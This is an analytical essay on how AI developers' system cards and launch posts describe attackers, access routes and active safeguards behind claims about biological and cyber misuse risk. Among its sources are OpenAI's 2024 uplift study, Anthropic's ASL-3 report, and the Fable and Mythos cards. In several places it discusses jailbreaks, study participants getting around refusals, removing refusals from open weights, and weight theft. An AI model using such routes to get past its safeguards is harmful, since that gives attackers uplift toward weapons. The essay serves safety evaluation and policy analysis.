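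Anthropic and OpenAI were clearer about safeguards in their later cards. Anthropic ran its Claude 3 tests on a version that refused less, and it ran its biology trial both with and without safeguards. The o3 card is fairly clear about safeguards, despite its modest STREAM scores. On long-form questions about biological threats, the helpful-only versions of o3 and o4-mini scored above 20% at every stage of the process, while the launch versions consistently refused all the operational planning steps.

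### OpenAI's biological-threat study of January 2024

The January 2024 study states its conditions in much more detail than the cards do. OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 improved people's access to information about creating known biological threats, compared with the internet alone. It recruited 50 experts with biology PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Within each group, OpenAI randomly assigned 25 people to use only the internet and their own knowledge, and 25 to use GPT-4 as well.

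Participants worked alone, under supervision, on five written tasks covering the stages from the first idea to the release of an agent. They had up to five hours. Specialists from the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific designed each task around a different agent and process, so that nobody would learn one complete route. Graders scored the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation, without knowing which had involved GPT-4. OpenAI also recorded the time taken and asked participants to rate the difficulty.

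The two groups used different versions of GPT-4. The experts had a research-only version that answered dangerous biology questions without refusing. The students had the standard version, equivalent to one in OpenAI's API. OpenAI restricted the research-only version to the experts because of its sensitivity, and monitored them in person at a secure site. Neither version could browse the web or use data-analysis tools.

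| Average gain over internet only, on a 10-point scale | Experts with research-only GPT-4 | Students with standard GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

OpenAI summarised this as "at most a mild uplift". None of the differences was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms when a study makes many comparisons. According to a footnote, the accuracy difference would have been significant if OpenAI had tested only total accuracy and skipped the correction. OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy, the level it had chosen as concerning. More people with GPT-4 reached that score on almost every task, but these differences weren't significant either.

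A study of this size could easily miss a real effect. With 25 people in each set, a one-sided test at the usual 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations:

(1.645 + 0.842) × √(2/25) ≈ 0.70

OpenAI compared five measures on five tasks for two groups. If its correction covered all 50 combinations, the significance level would fall from 5% to 0.1%, and the smallest detectable difference would rise to about 1.1 standard deviations. OpenAI acknowledged that it could detect only very large effects. It added that standard significance tests guard against false positives, but a false negative could be much more harmful in a warning system for dangerous models.

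The results also can't show whether experts gain more from GPT-4 than students do, because the experts had a different model as well as more knowledge. The gap between 0.88 and 0.25 could come from expertise, the lack of refusals, or chance. OpenAI declined to compare the groups, but its reason was that its students were older and better educated than it had planned. It did warn that the experts' gains might not appear with public versions of GPT-4, which had more protections.

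A simple text search of the conversation logs found refusals or technical errors in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. Students also spent a noticeable amount of time trying to get around the protections. A second method, which used GPT-4 to classify the responses, found a smaller gap, with problems in 28 student responses and 17 expert ones. The standard model did not refuse everything, but its refusals may still have reduced how much it helped the students.

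The stated conditions also help explain an apparent contradiction with the GPT-4 card. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had shortened some research by several hours, but its 2024 study found no evidence of time savings for either group. The 2023 testers were specialists who chose their own questions, while the 2024 tasks took only about 20 to 30 minutes each, too short for anyone to save hours. Another study, by Mouton and colleagues, had concluded that language models did not improve access to this kind of information. OpenAI suggested that its unguarded model might partly explain why it reached a different conclusion, along with its larger sample and different tasks and scoring.

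### The "pre-mitigation" and "post-mitigation" labels

Six weeks before the study, OpenAI had introduced two labels that could have made the safeguards condition a routine part of its reporting. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defines "pre-mitigation" risk as the risk from a model without protections and "post-mitigation" risk as the risk that remains once they are in place. OpenAI planned to run the same tests on both versions and grade each risk as low, medium, high or critical. The pre-mitigation grade would also cover versions fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse.

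If a model's pre-mitigation grade was high, OpenAI had to tighten its security against theft of the model. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its post-mitigation grade was medium or lower. This division is sensible because a thief with the weights could run the model without the filters.

The two labels show whether protections were on, but not which ones. OpenAI's examples of mitigations included refusals, removing material from the training data and restricting a model to trusted users. Because the post-mitigation label combines safeguards with access, a grade of medium could describe a public app with strong refusals or a model with much weaker safeguards that only vetted people can use. It isn't clear how account monitoring would affect the grade, since OpenAI tested versions of a model and monitoring isn't part of any version.

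The labels don't describe the attacker, so a reader has to look up each grade's definition in the framework. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, medium means that the model gives meaningful help to existing experts who want to create a known threat. High means that the model either enables an expert to develop a novel threat or meaningfully helps anyone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, to create a CBRN threat. The label "high" doesn't distinguish between these very different attackers. The cyber definitions are even less specific. Medium refers to making "operators" more productive, for example by doubling their speed, and one way to reach high is for the model to find and exploit valuable weaknesses without human intervention. None of these definitions gives the attacker's budget, time or access route.

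The framework's scorecard template had separate columns for pre-mitigation and post-mitigation grades, but OpenAI gave o3-mini a single grade in each category: medium for weapons, persuasion and model autonomy, and low for cybersecurity. The scorecard doesn't label these grades as either. A reader could easily take them to be post-mitigation, because the rule below them allows deployment only of models with a post-mitigation score of medium or lower.

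In *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI renamed its scorecards Capabilities Reports, which assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, and added separate Safeguards Reports on the design and effectiveness of the protections. The o3 launch was the first under the new framework. The models fell below the high threshold in every category, so they did not trigger a Safeguards Report, though OpenAI said it had deployed significant protections anyway. A developer following this rule has to report fully on its safeguards only after a model reaches the high threshold.

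### Why a missing ability seemed to be enough

The rule follows from the typical claim of the period. Anthropic reported that its Claude 3 results showed "no indicators of catastrophic risk", and OpenAI placed o3 below its high threshold. If a model gives attackers no help, it doesn't matter whether they steal the weights or use a free account, or which filters they meet. In the formula from the earlier invented example, filters make no difference when *m*, the success rate with the unguarded model, equals *b*, the rate with search alone.

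That argument is valid, but it requires *m* to come from a model without safeguards. Anthropic's Claude 3 trial shows what can go wrong otherwise. People using the model with safeguards were no more accurate or faster than people using only internet search. Without safeguards, Anthropic found what it believed was a minor gain in accuracy, and people also took less time. If it had tested only the guarded version, it could have reported that Claude 3 gave no help at all, and the statement would have been wrong for anyone who got past the safeguards. (Anthropic gave no figures for the gains, so it is hard to say how wrong.)

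Developers also rarely showed that *m* equalled *b*, only that the difference was below a threshold or too small for their study to detect. A small difference can matter when many people have access, so a reader may need to know about access and safeguards even for a model below a threshold.

The tests may also understate what the models can do. OpenAI called the o3 results a lower bound. Anthropic suspected that it had not drawn out everything Claude 3 could do, because the model did worse than its predecessor on some biological design tests. How much more an attacker could draw out depends partly on access. During the GPT-4 tests, a red teamer connected the model to tools for searching the literature, finding molecules and checking suppliers. Starting from a harmless leukemia drug, the combined system found alternative chemicals that could be bought. Someone with only a chat window couldn't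 have set this up as easily. A test without tools, such as the January 2024 study, is therefore better evidence about a person with a basic chat window than about a programmer with an API account.

Whether the claim is true can also depend on the attacker. By OpenAI's account, it would have been roughly right in April 2025 to say that o3 could not help novices, but wrong to say the same about experts.

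The developers' reasoning was still defensible. Anthropic set its biological thresholds low so that crossing one would prompt expert review, not prove that the model was dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic also kept control of their models, so they could respond if somebody found a better way to draw out a dangerous ability. For a closed model well below its threshold, leaving out the access route was probably a minor omission in 2024.

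### Models with public weights

Meta could not rely on the same control for Llama 3, because anyone can download the model's weights. Meta claimed a "low risk" that releasing the models would increase the danger from biological or chemical attacks. The access route is *partly stated* because the claim is about "release", but the paper doesn't describe an attacker who has the weights and modifies them. Participants in the trial used a system that Meta had prepared.

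That system was fairly powerful for its time. The teams with Llama 3 had web search, code execution and hundreds of relevant scientific papers, while the comparison teams had only the internet. Experts scored the plans on measures such as accuracy, detail and chance of success. Meta found no significant uplift overall, for either model size, or for chemical and biological scenarios separately. Its account mentions a power analysis, which checks whether a sample is large enough, but gives neither the number of teams nor their scores. Testing the model with these tools makes the result more convincing than testing it alone would have, but without those figures a reader can't tell how large an effect the study might have missed.

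In its cyber trial, Meta divided 62 internal volunteers evenly into novices and experts. Everyone first attempted a hacking challenge using only the internet, then a different one of similar difficulty using both the internet and Llama 3. Neither group improved significantly. Since the volunteers had some practice by the second challenge, the result is fairly good evidence against a large benefit from Llama 3, unless that challenge was harder than Meta intended.

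*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* does not specify for either trial whether participants had the released model, with its trained refusals, or a version that answered everything. This matters a great deal for the weapons trial, because if the model could refuse, refusals may have kept some teams from benefiting, and a person with the weights can remove them by further training. The finding of no significant uplift is much stronger evidence about such a person if the model could not refuse. The January 2024 study gives some reason to think that refusals would not have hidden a large effect, since the standard GPT-4 refused in only about a tenth of student conversations. But GPT-4 is a different model with different training, so that result can't settle the question for Llama 3.

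Meta also released Llama Guard 3, a separate model that checks prompts and answers for harmful content. It reduced rule-breaking responses by 65% on average across Meta's benchmarks. Meta encouraged developers to use it and configure it for their own products, but an attacker running a private copy of Llama 3 can leave it out. A score measured with Llama Guard switched on applies to products that include the filter and is very weak evidence of what such an attacker could do.

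Leaving fine-tuning out of the assessment is also harder to justify for public weights. OpenAI could exclude custom fine-tuning from its GPT-4 card and assess it separately before offering it to customers. Meta had no way to stop people who had downloaded Llama 3 from fine-tuning it, or to recall their copies if someone later found a better way to draw out dangerous abilities. The claim that an open model lacks an ability therefore has to allow for techniques developed after release. The access route is easier to infer for an open model than for a closed one, but a missing safeguards condition weakens the claim more.

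By spring 2025, the argument that a model poses little risk because it lacks the necessary ability was becoming harder to make for OpenAI's closed models, too. In the o3 card, OpenAI said it expected its models to be able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats "in the near future". In June, Axios reported in *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) that the company expected forthcoming models to reach the high level of its framework.

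## What have system cards stated since developers began to rely on safeguards?

Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI stopped saying that their strongest models lacked dangerous biological abilities, according to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (Stein-Perlman, 2025). Each now acknowledged that its best model might substantially help extremists, though not states, make biological weapons. The developers based their case for releasing these models on filters, to stop extremists from misusing the models through the developer's service, and on security, to stop extremists from getting the model weights.

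Anthropic was the first to rely on safeguards, with Claude Opus 4 in May. OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can run code and operate a web browser, and Google DeepMind in August with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. xAI released Grok 4 in July but announced only in August that the model needed safeguards. Developers still made the older kind of claim about weaker models. Anthropic judged that the more modest gains of Claude Sonnet 4, launched alongside Opus 4, did not approach the level of concern.

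### Precaution at Anthropic and OpenAI

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI said that its model had definitely reached the dangerous level. Anthropic defined that level as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain or use CBRN weapons. Its safety policy required models with this ability to have AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, a set of deployment and security requirements. In the Opus 4 card, Anthropic reported that it could not rule out that the model had this ability. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company turned the protections on because Opus 4 had done clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. Anthropic was still working out whether the model needed ASL-3 and kept the option of turning the protections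 off.

OpenAI likewise treated ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology and chemistry and activated the matching safeguards, but acknowledged that it lacked "definitive evidence" of meaningful help. Stein-Perlman's "might" is therefore accurate, and neither launch is proof of a dangerous ability.

Before 2025, a developer could treat an inconclusive test as no sign of danger. Anthropic and OpenAI have since responded to inconclusive tests by adding protections, which is more cautious but gives developers less reason to test ability thoroughly. In the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold if the relevant protections are already in place. It also says it may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the state of the art. This is a sensible use of testers' time, but it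 gives readers less evidence about the model without safeguards and makes them rely more on the description of those safeguards.

### The arithmetic of a claim about safeguards

The earlier invented example shows why this kind of claim needs all three conditions. Older claims relied on a novice's success rate with an unguarded model being close to the rate with internet search. Newer claims allow that it may be well above that rate, and rely on the filters stopping close to 100% of attempts.

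But *f* varies with the attacker and the filters, and for someone with an unguarded copy of the weights it is zero. If *p* is the share of attackers who have such a copy, the average success rate becomes:

*b* + [*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)] × (*m* − *b*)

With the same invented rates as before, 2% for search and 6% for the unguarded model, the results are:

| Attackers with an unguarded copy | Filters stop 95% of attempts | Filters stop 99% of attempts |
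|---|---|---|
| None | 2.20% | 2.04% |
| One in ten | 2.58% | 2.44% |

The better filters remove four-fifths of the added risk if nobody has a copy, but only about a quarter if one attacker in ten has one. A developer that reports excellent filters and says nothing about access may be leaving out most of the risk.

To meet the ASL-3 deployment standard in its own policy, Anthropic must show through red teaming that "threat actors with realistic access levels and resources" are highly unlikely to consistently get seriously useful help from any generally accessible system. A footnote adds that a model might be unable to pass if the developer released its weights or let untrusted users fine-tune it without moderation. Anthropic decides what counts as realistic, because the standard doesn't specify the hours of red teaming, the level of access or the pass mark.

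### Misusers and thieves in the Opus 4 safeguards report

Misusing a model and stealing its weights take different skills, so a full safeguards claim has to describe two attackers, and Anthropic describes both. The misuser is an individual or group with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, who needs help repeatedly over a long period. Getting that help would typically require a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its protections. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work reliably across many questions. In a companion report on the deployment safeguards, it describes the most concerning ones as drawing out detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a domain.

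That makes the claim narrower than it may sound. Anthropic did not design the ASL-3 measures to stop a user from extracting a single, commonly available fact, so posting one such answer online doesn't show that they failed. The description also doesn't state how much money or time the misuser has. Anthropic withheld the details of its threat models to avoid encouraging attempts, and said it was unsure, among other things, how long an attacker would need access and how many potential attackers there were.

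The list of thieves is more specific and includes hacktivists, criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, some employees, and state-sponsored groups that use broad, untargeted attacks. Anthropic does not claim protection against states that target it specifically, or against the roughly ten non-state groups with state-level resources. The phrase "though not states" is a slight simplification for theft, because the security standard covers some state-sponsored attacks.

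It also excludes "sophisticated insiders". The term is misleading because Anthropic uses it for any employee who has persistent access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access, even a careless junior engineer. Stein-Perlman calls the exclusion dubious because it probably covers many employees, and an outsider who hacked one of them would gain the same access. He adds that Anthropic introduced the exclusion just before it had to meet the standard. Anthropic partly addresses his objection by requiring a physical security key, a written justification and a second person's approval for time-limited access to the weights, so one stolen password shouldn't be enough. Two-party control makes theft harder, but the claim still excludes these insiders.

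The reason for excluding determined states has a larger gap. In its policy, Anthropic expects further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully add to what those states can already do. This is reasonable if a state that steals the model keeps it. But Stein-Perlman points out that a sophisticated thief might sell, publish or insecurely store the weights, and that the developers avoid discussing this. The model could then reach the person with an undergraduate degree whom the filters were supposed to stop. A description of the access route should therefore cover second-hand copies as well as direct theft.

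Anthropic describes the safeguards on Opus 4 in specific terms. Classifiers, which are separate language models trained to recognise harmful exchanges, check the model's inputs and outputs and block answers in real time. Slower monitoring looks for jailbreaks afterwards, and outside researchers can earn rewards for reporting them. Vetted organisations can receive exemptions from certain blocks but are still monitored. Anthropic says it applies the classifiers consistently when another company hosts the model, though its monitoring there differs somewhat in technical detail. The report therefore covers ordinary customers, customers of partner platforms, exempted users and thieves.

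Two details limit what the safeguards evidence supports. The threshold covers all CBRN weapons, but according to a footnote, the classifiers initially targeted only biological ones. Outside researchers also began testing the classifiers before the launch on Sonnet 3.7, an older model, and Anthropic later moved the programme to Opus 4. A filter outside the model may well be about as effective with a different model, but refusals are trained into each model, so a result for Sonnet 3.7's refusals would be much weaker evidence about Opus 4.

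### Disclosure by the other three developers

The other developers published less about the same kinds of protection. The table gives Stein-Perlman's findings as of August 2025.

| Developer and model | Protection against misuse through the service | Protection against theft of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Outline of a classifier plan, with decent evidence that it works | Names the groups it covers and excludes |
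| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 | Outline of a classifier plan, with decent evidence that it works | Says it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and names no thief |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Almost no information | Says it meets level 2 of a security scale from the think tank RAND |
| xAI, Grok 4 | "Filters", with no explanation of what they are | Says it can stop "a motivated non-state actor" |

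xAI named its thief, which OpenAI did not, but Stein-Perlman found its security claim very implausible. Few technology companies are that secure, and xAI gave no supporting evidence. He found Google DeepMind's more modest claim entirely credible and its level of security too low for the risk. A mark of *stated* would therefore have rewarded the least believable claim in the table.

Stein-Perlman also notes that some companies' protections against misuse looked adequate when switched on, but it was unclear whether they were always on. A developer can describe its filters fully and still not mention that a product or group of customers doesn't have them. Stein-Perlman is a critic who runs a scorecard of AI companies. He considers misuse through the service a smaller problem than weight theft or models that pursue their own goals, but his complaint about missing detail doesn't depend on that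 ranking.

Google DeepMind has since raised its security target. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a summary of the revised policy, the standard for misuse risks now adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state actors. This gives readers a clearer idea of who might attempt theft, but they have to look in the policy to find it.

xAI's cards changed in a different way. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) groups risks into malicious use and loss of control. By April 2026, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) still used those groups for the model's behaviour but had a separate assessment of dual-use capabilities, covering CBRN, cyber and harmful manipulation. The division helps with the safeguards condition, because it keeps refusal rates apart from capability scores.

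### Fable and Mythos, two products from one model

Anthropic's 2026 models make it harder to say which product a risk statement covers. In June, the company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model. It did the same with version 5.1 in September and version 5.2 in November. Anthropic's card for the 5.1 pair gives these differences:

| | Fable 5.1 | Mythos 5.1 |
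|---|---|---|
| Direct access | General public | Vetted people and organisations |
| Biology | Additional blocks on high-risk, dual-use work | Looser blocks for users vetted through the Life Sciences Verification Program |
| Cyber | Additional blocks on potentially harmful offensive work | Looser blocks for vetted users planned for "the near future" |
| Indirect access | None described | Claude Security, a code-scanning product open to all Enterprise customers |

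The last row matters because only direct access is limited to vetted users. Enterprise customers can use Claude Security to benefit from Mythos 5.1's ability to find weaknesses in code, and it also suggests patches for people to review. This route is much narrower than an open conversation with the model, and Anthropic discloses it plainly in the summary and introduction.

The results in the cyber row are for Mythos 5.1 with safeguards off. Anthropic says they reflect what is available to people with access to that model for cybersecurity, but the same system card describes the programme that would give outside cyber users this access as coming in the near future. Some partners may already have had it, but readers can't tell who they were. By November, organisations could apply for both kinds of access, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

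Vetted users may not all have Mythos with the same safeguards either. The programmes loosen safeguards by field, which suggests that a vetted biologist wouldn't automatically get the cyber exemptions. Anthropic also says it applied the expanded restrictions on dual-use biology research that it chose for Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1. This is hard to reconcile with the card's description elsewhere of a model without safeguards.

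Another uncertainty about Fable's biology safeguards is which version Fable 5.1 uses. Anthropic said in September that Fable 5.1 has "the same biological safeguards we deployed with Claude Fable 5". But the company had loosened those safeguards in August, as Constantin reported, so this could mean either the original June version or the August one. Anthropic avoids this ambiguity for cyber by comparing Fable 5.1 with Fable 5 "at launch".

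Anthropic usually names the product when it describes an ability, but is less precise when it describes a risk. It says that Mythos 5.1 may have CB-1 capabilities, which concern known weapons, but falls short of CB-2, which concerns new ones. These statements also apply to Fable 5.1's underlying abilities, because the two products have identical weights. Anthropic judges catastrophic risk "in this category" to be low but not negligible, without naming either product. The protections it lists include classifiers and controls on who gets exemptions from them, so the judgement probably covers all users together. Anthropic does not compare the risk from vetted accounts with the risk from public ones in that passage.

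The newer 5.2 card continues the practice for abilities. The passages quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the card by Mowshowitz (2026), name Mythos 5.2 throughout. They describe an exercise in which teams had 16 hours to work on research problems with the model. Of the 16 participants in a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 said the task would have been impossible in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of CB-2 but wants Anthropic to say what result would have changed its decision.

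Ordinary benchmarks for the same launch use the opposite setting. Fable's scores on Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* come from the version with safeguards on unless otherwise noted. Switching between the two settings is reasonable, since customers want to know what they will get and risk assessors want to know what the model can do, but it makes labels easy to mix up. Anthropic corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three places two days after publishing the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card, which Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reviewed for transparency.

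### Test participants and the assumed novice

A reader who knows the attacker and the product still can't tell whether the tests involved anyone like that attacker. The CB-1 attacker might have an undergraduate degree, but most of the people whose results Anthropic reports for Mythos 5.1 had far more training. Two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it 0 out of 4. The biology experts' median rating was 2, which on Anthropic's scale means the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. A novice could hardly use that scale, because some of its levels are defined by what an expert gains.

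A separate exercise paired five PhD biologists with specialists in using language models and gave them 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the plant-disease specialists' plans from the general microbiologists' plans, and one generalist team beat a specialist team on every measure. Anthropic takes this as a sign that generalists can largely make up for missing expertise, although the plant-disease specialists noticed some technical problems that the model had not flagged. The exercise is useful evidence on whether a model can replace rare experts (the CB-2 question), but people with PhDs and a dedicated AI specialist are a poor stand-in for the CB-1 attacker.

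Anthropic also had its STEM Fellows, a group of its staff, try to design a new or enhanced agent. Reviewers rated their plans marginally feasible, and the fellows found they needed their own expertise to ask useful questions. Across the red teaming, users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors. A novice might therefore get less usable help than the expert ratings suggest. But a novice also starts with less knowledge and so has more to gain, and the reported results can't show which effect is larger.

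The automated CB-1 tests have no participants, so they give only weak evidence of how much the described attacker gains. Anthropic concludes that the results support the view that the model's abilities may cross the CB-1 threshold, and it conservatively treats the model as having done so. That is enough for deciding whether to add safeguards.

### Attackers in the cyber claims

Cyber claims often don't describe the attacker. Anthropic uses two tiers for cyber capability. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful technical help with known attack methods but still needs human input to complete large operations. A Tier 2 model can run whole operations by itself and develop new methods. Anthropic places Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 and says that it is getting closer to Tier 2. Neither definition describes the person using the model. This omission makes some sense for Tier 2, because a fully autonomous attack requires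 little skill from the person who starts it. But large operations at Tier 1 depend on human input, so readers need to know whether a beginner could provide it or only a professional.

These tiers come from Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which the company wrote to meet new disclosure rules. The EU AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect in January 2026.

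OpenAI's definition of its highest cyber level, Critical, does not specify an attacker either. As OpenAI explained before releasing GPT-6 Astra, its framework rates a model Critical if it can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a high-level goal. The attacker could be anyone able to type that goal. When an attack requires less skill, a claim about it depends more on who has access to the model and which safeguards they meet.

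OpenAI had rated an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the lower High level, and then announced that it could not rule out critical abilities in its next model. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists tighter isolation and encryption of saved copies of the model among the new protections. Encryption addresses theft but not misuse by customers. To limit misuse, OpenAI blocked advanced work such as creating exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, and planned to give users in a trusted-access programme wider use later.

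Android Central also reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. A product that blocks exploit creation shouldn't be able to do that, so the score presumably comes from a less restricted version, though Android Central doesn't specify which version was tested. OpenAI reports that Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to harmful requests, but that result describes how the model behaves when someone asks for help, so it shouldn't be combined with the ExploitBench score into one verdict.

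Anthropic labels its own cyber results much better. It tested Mythos 5.1 through the API with safeguards off, and warns that the ExploitBench result may not be comparable with leaderboard entries from deployed products. Mythos 5.1 produced full exploits in 222 of 410 runs across two versions of ExploitBench. In a test based on an old version of Firefox, it succeeded in 245 of 250 trials, compared with 131 for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic states that the target lacked the browser's process sandbox, a layer that normally contains an attack. Anyone who took the figure as a success rate against ordinary Firefox users would be badly misled.

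Anthropic publishes no cyber capability scores for Fable 5.1. The model's classifiers triggered consistently across all the cyber tests, and on most interfaces a blocked request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 provides no uplift on cyber tasks over Opus 4.8.

The conclusion holds for the tasks Anthropic tested, with the filters working as intended. But it compares two capable models, so it doesn't show how much either adds to ordinary tools. It also doesn't cover an attacker who gets past the filters, which Anthropic considers extremely difficult but possible. The word "tasks" is also too broad, because Anthropic deliberately lets all Fable 5.1 users look for vulnerabilities in source code, though it blocks the same search in compiled programs, where attackers have more to gain. Allowed requests don't fall back to Opus 4.8, so public users get the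 newer model's full ability on them. The blocked tests can't show how far that exceeds Opus 4.8's ability.

For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind assessed cyber risk by studying examples of high-impact attacks, having experts estimate the cost of each step, and asking how far AI could reduce it. This could help identify attackers, since more people could carry out a cheaper attack, but a reader would still need to know the attacker's budget to use the estimate. Google DeepMind's test tasks don't specify the attacker either. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes hacking challenges at undergraduate, graduate and professional levels, but those labels refer to the difficulty of the task, not the skill of the person using the model.

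Google DeepMind's thresholds make the safeguards condition fairly clear, because it defines its Critical Capability Levels as abilities that may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary of Google's document, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level, and mitigations remained active. Under Google DeepMind's definition, the mitigations can't have kept the model below the critical level, though the summary could be read that way, because the level concerns the model without them.

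### Marks for six claims

Anthropic's ASL-3 report and its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 contain six central claims about misuse, four on CBRN weapons and two on cyber attacks.

| Claim | Threat actor | Access route | Active safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN: Opus 4's protections withstand persistent misuse | Stated: "basic technical backgrounds" | Stated: "generally accessible systems" | Stated: classifiers, monitoring and others |
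| CBRN: most thieves would fail to get Opus 4's weights | Stated: a list of groups | Stated: theft, by six kinds of attack | Stated: two-party control and others |
| CBRN: Mythos 5.1 may have CB-1 capabilities | Stated: "basic technical backgrounds" | Partly stated: routes described, but not tied to the claim | Partly stated: "several scores" from a helpful-only version |
| CBRN: CB-1 risk is low but not negligible | Stated: the CB-1 attacker | Partly stated: neither product named | Stated: classifiers, access controls and others |
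| Cyber: Mythos 5.1 is in Tier 1 | Partly stated: "bad actors" | Stated: users with cyber access to Mythos 5.1 | Stated: "with safeguards off" |
| Cyber: Fable 5.1 adds nothing to Opus 4.8 | Partly stated: general users | Stated: the public product | Stated: a two-stage filter |

Safeguards are marked *stated* for five of the six claims, more than any other condition, as one would expect from a developer whose case depends on them. The access route is marked *stated* for four, whereas none of the five documents from 2023 to early 2025 explicitly tied its main claim to a route. The six claims can't give a rate for the industry, because they all come from one unusually open developer and the sample leaves out the cards for Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark, among others.

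The attacker also gets the mark four times, but only for CBRN weapons, and it is the only condition that Anthropic states in every CBRN claim. The access route is the weakest condition in the CBRN claims. The weakest in the cyber claims is the attacker, since neither claim describes one more specifically than "bad actors" or the general public. OpenAI's Critical level and Google DeepMind's cost estimates also lack a specific attacker, so the threat actor in cyber claims is the condition that these developers now state least often.

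## Do release announcements repeat the conditions given in the system card?

Release announcements repeat the conditions only in part. Anthropic's and OpenAI's posts for four launches between May 2025 and November 2026 all give some information about who could use the model and what safeguards it had. Only one describes an attacker, and that attacker doesn't match the misuser in Anthropic's fuller report.

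The table pairs a sentence from each post with the matching passage in a longer document. For GPT-5.6 Sol, that document is OpenAI's safety framework, which defines the threshold mentioned in the post. The marks for the two Fable and Mythos posts apply only to their opening paragraphs, and Anthropic discusses safety again later in both. These four launches are examples and can't show how often announcements repeat the conditions, especially as three are Anthropic's.

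| Launch | In the post | In the longer document | Threat actor | Access route | Active safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | "suitable against sophisticated non-state attackers" | Misusers with "basic technical backgrounds", and a list of thieves | Stated | Partly stated | Stated |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | "does not cross the Cyber Critical threshold" | Critical means attacks without human intervention, or from only a high-level goal | Not stated | Partly stated | Not stated |
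| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Mythos is "available only through our trusted access programs" | Only "direct access" is limited to vetted users | Not stated | Partly stated | Partly stated |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | "strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards" | Same model, with looser safeguards on Mythos | Not stated | Stated | Stated |

### Anthropic's three posts

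In its post on the Opus 4 protections, Anthropic described the whole ASL-3 standard, which covers both misuse and theft, as suitable against "sophisticated non-state attackers". That description roughly fits the thief, but the misuser in the longer report might have only an undergraduate science degree. A reader of the post could therefore think Anthropic was worried about skilled terrorists and not about people with ordinary training. Even for theft the phrase is too broad, because the report excludes many employees and the few non-state groups with state-level resources. In the main text of the post, Anthropic hints at the exclusion of employees by promising better protection against "more sophisticated insider threats".

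The post covers safeguards better. Anthropic repeated the caveat that it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the protections, as well as the limits on what they were meant to stop. It also explained one of its more than 100 security controls, a cap on the rate at which data can leave its secure computing systems. Model weights are very large files, so the cap makes copying them slow, and unusual traffic can reveal the theft. But the main text doesn't mention that some users get a model without the output filters, which Anthropic disclosed in its companion report on the deployment safeguards.

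Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (September 2026) opens by stating that Mythos 5.1 is available "only" through trusted access programmes. According to the system card, only *direct* access is restricted to these programmes, and Enterprise customers can still use the model indirectly through Claude Security. The announcement's sentence is inaccurate because it omits "direct", and it would mislead a reader trying to work out who can benefit from Mythos 5.1.

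In the same paragraph, Anthropic describes the safeguards on Mythos 5.1 as "specifically designed to support work in cybersecurity and the life sciences", while in the system card it calls them "more permissive". Someone who read only the first description could conclude that Mythos 5.1 has extra protection in those fields, when it has less.

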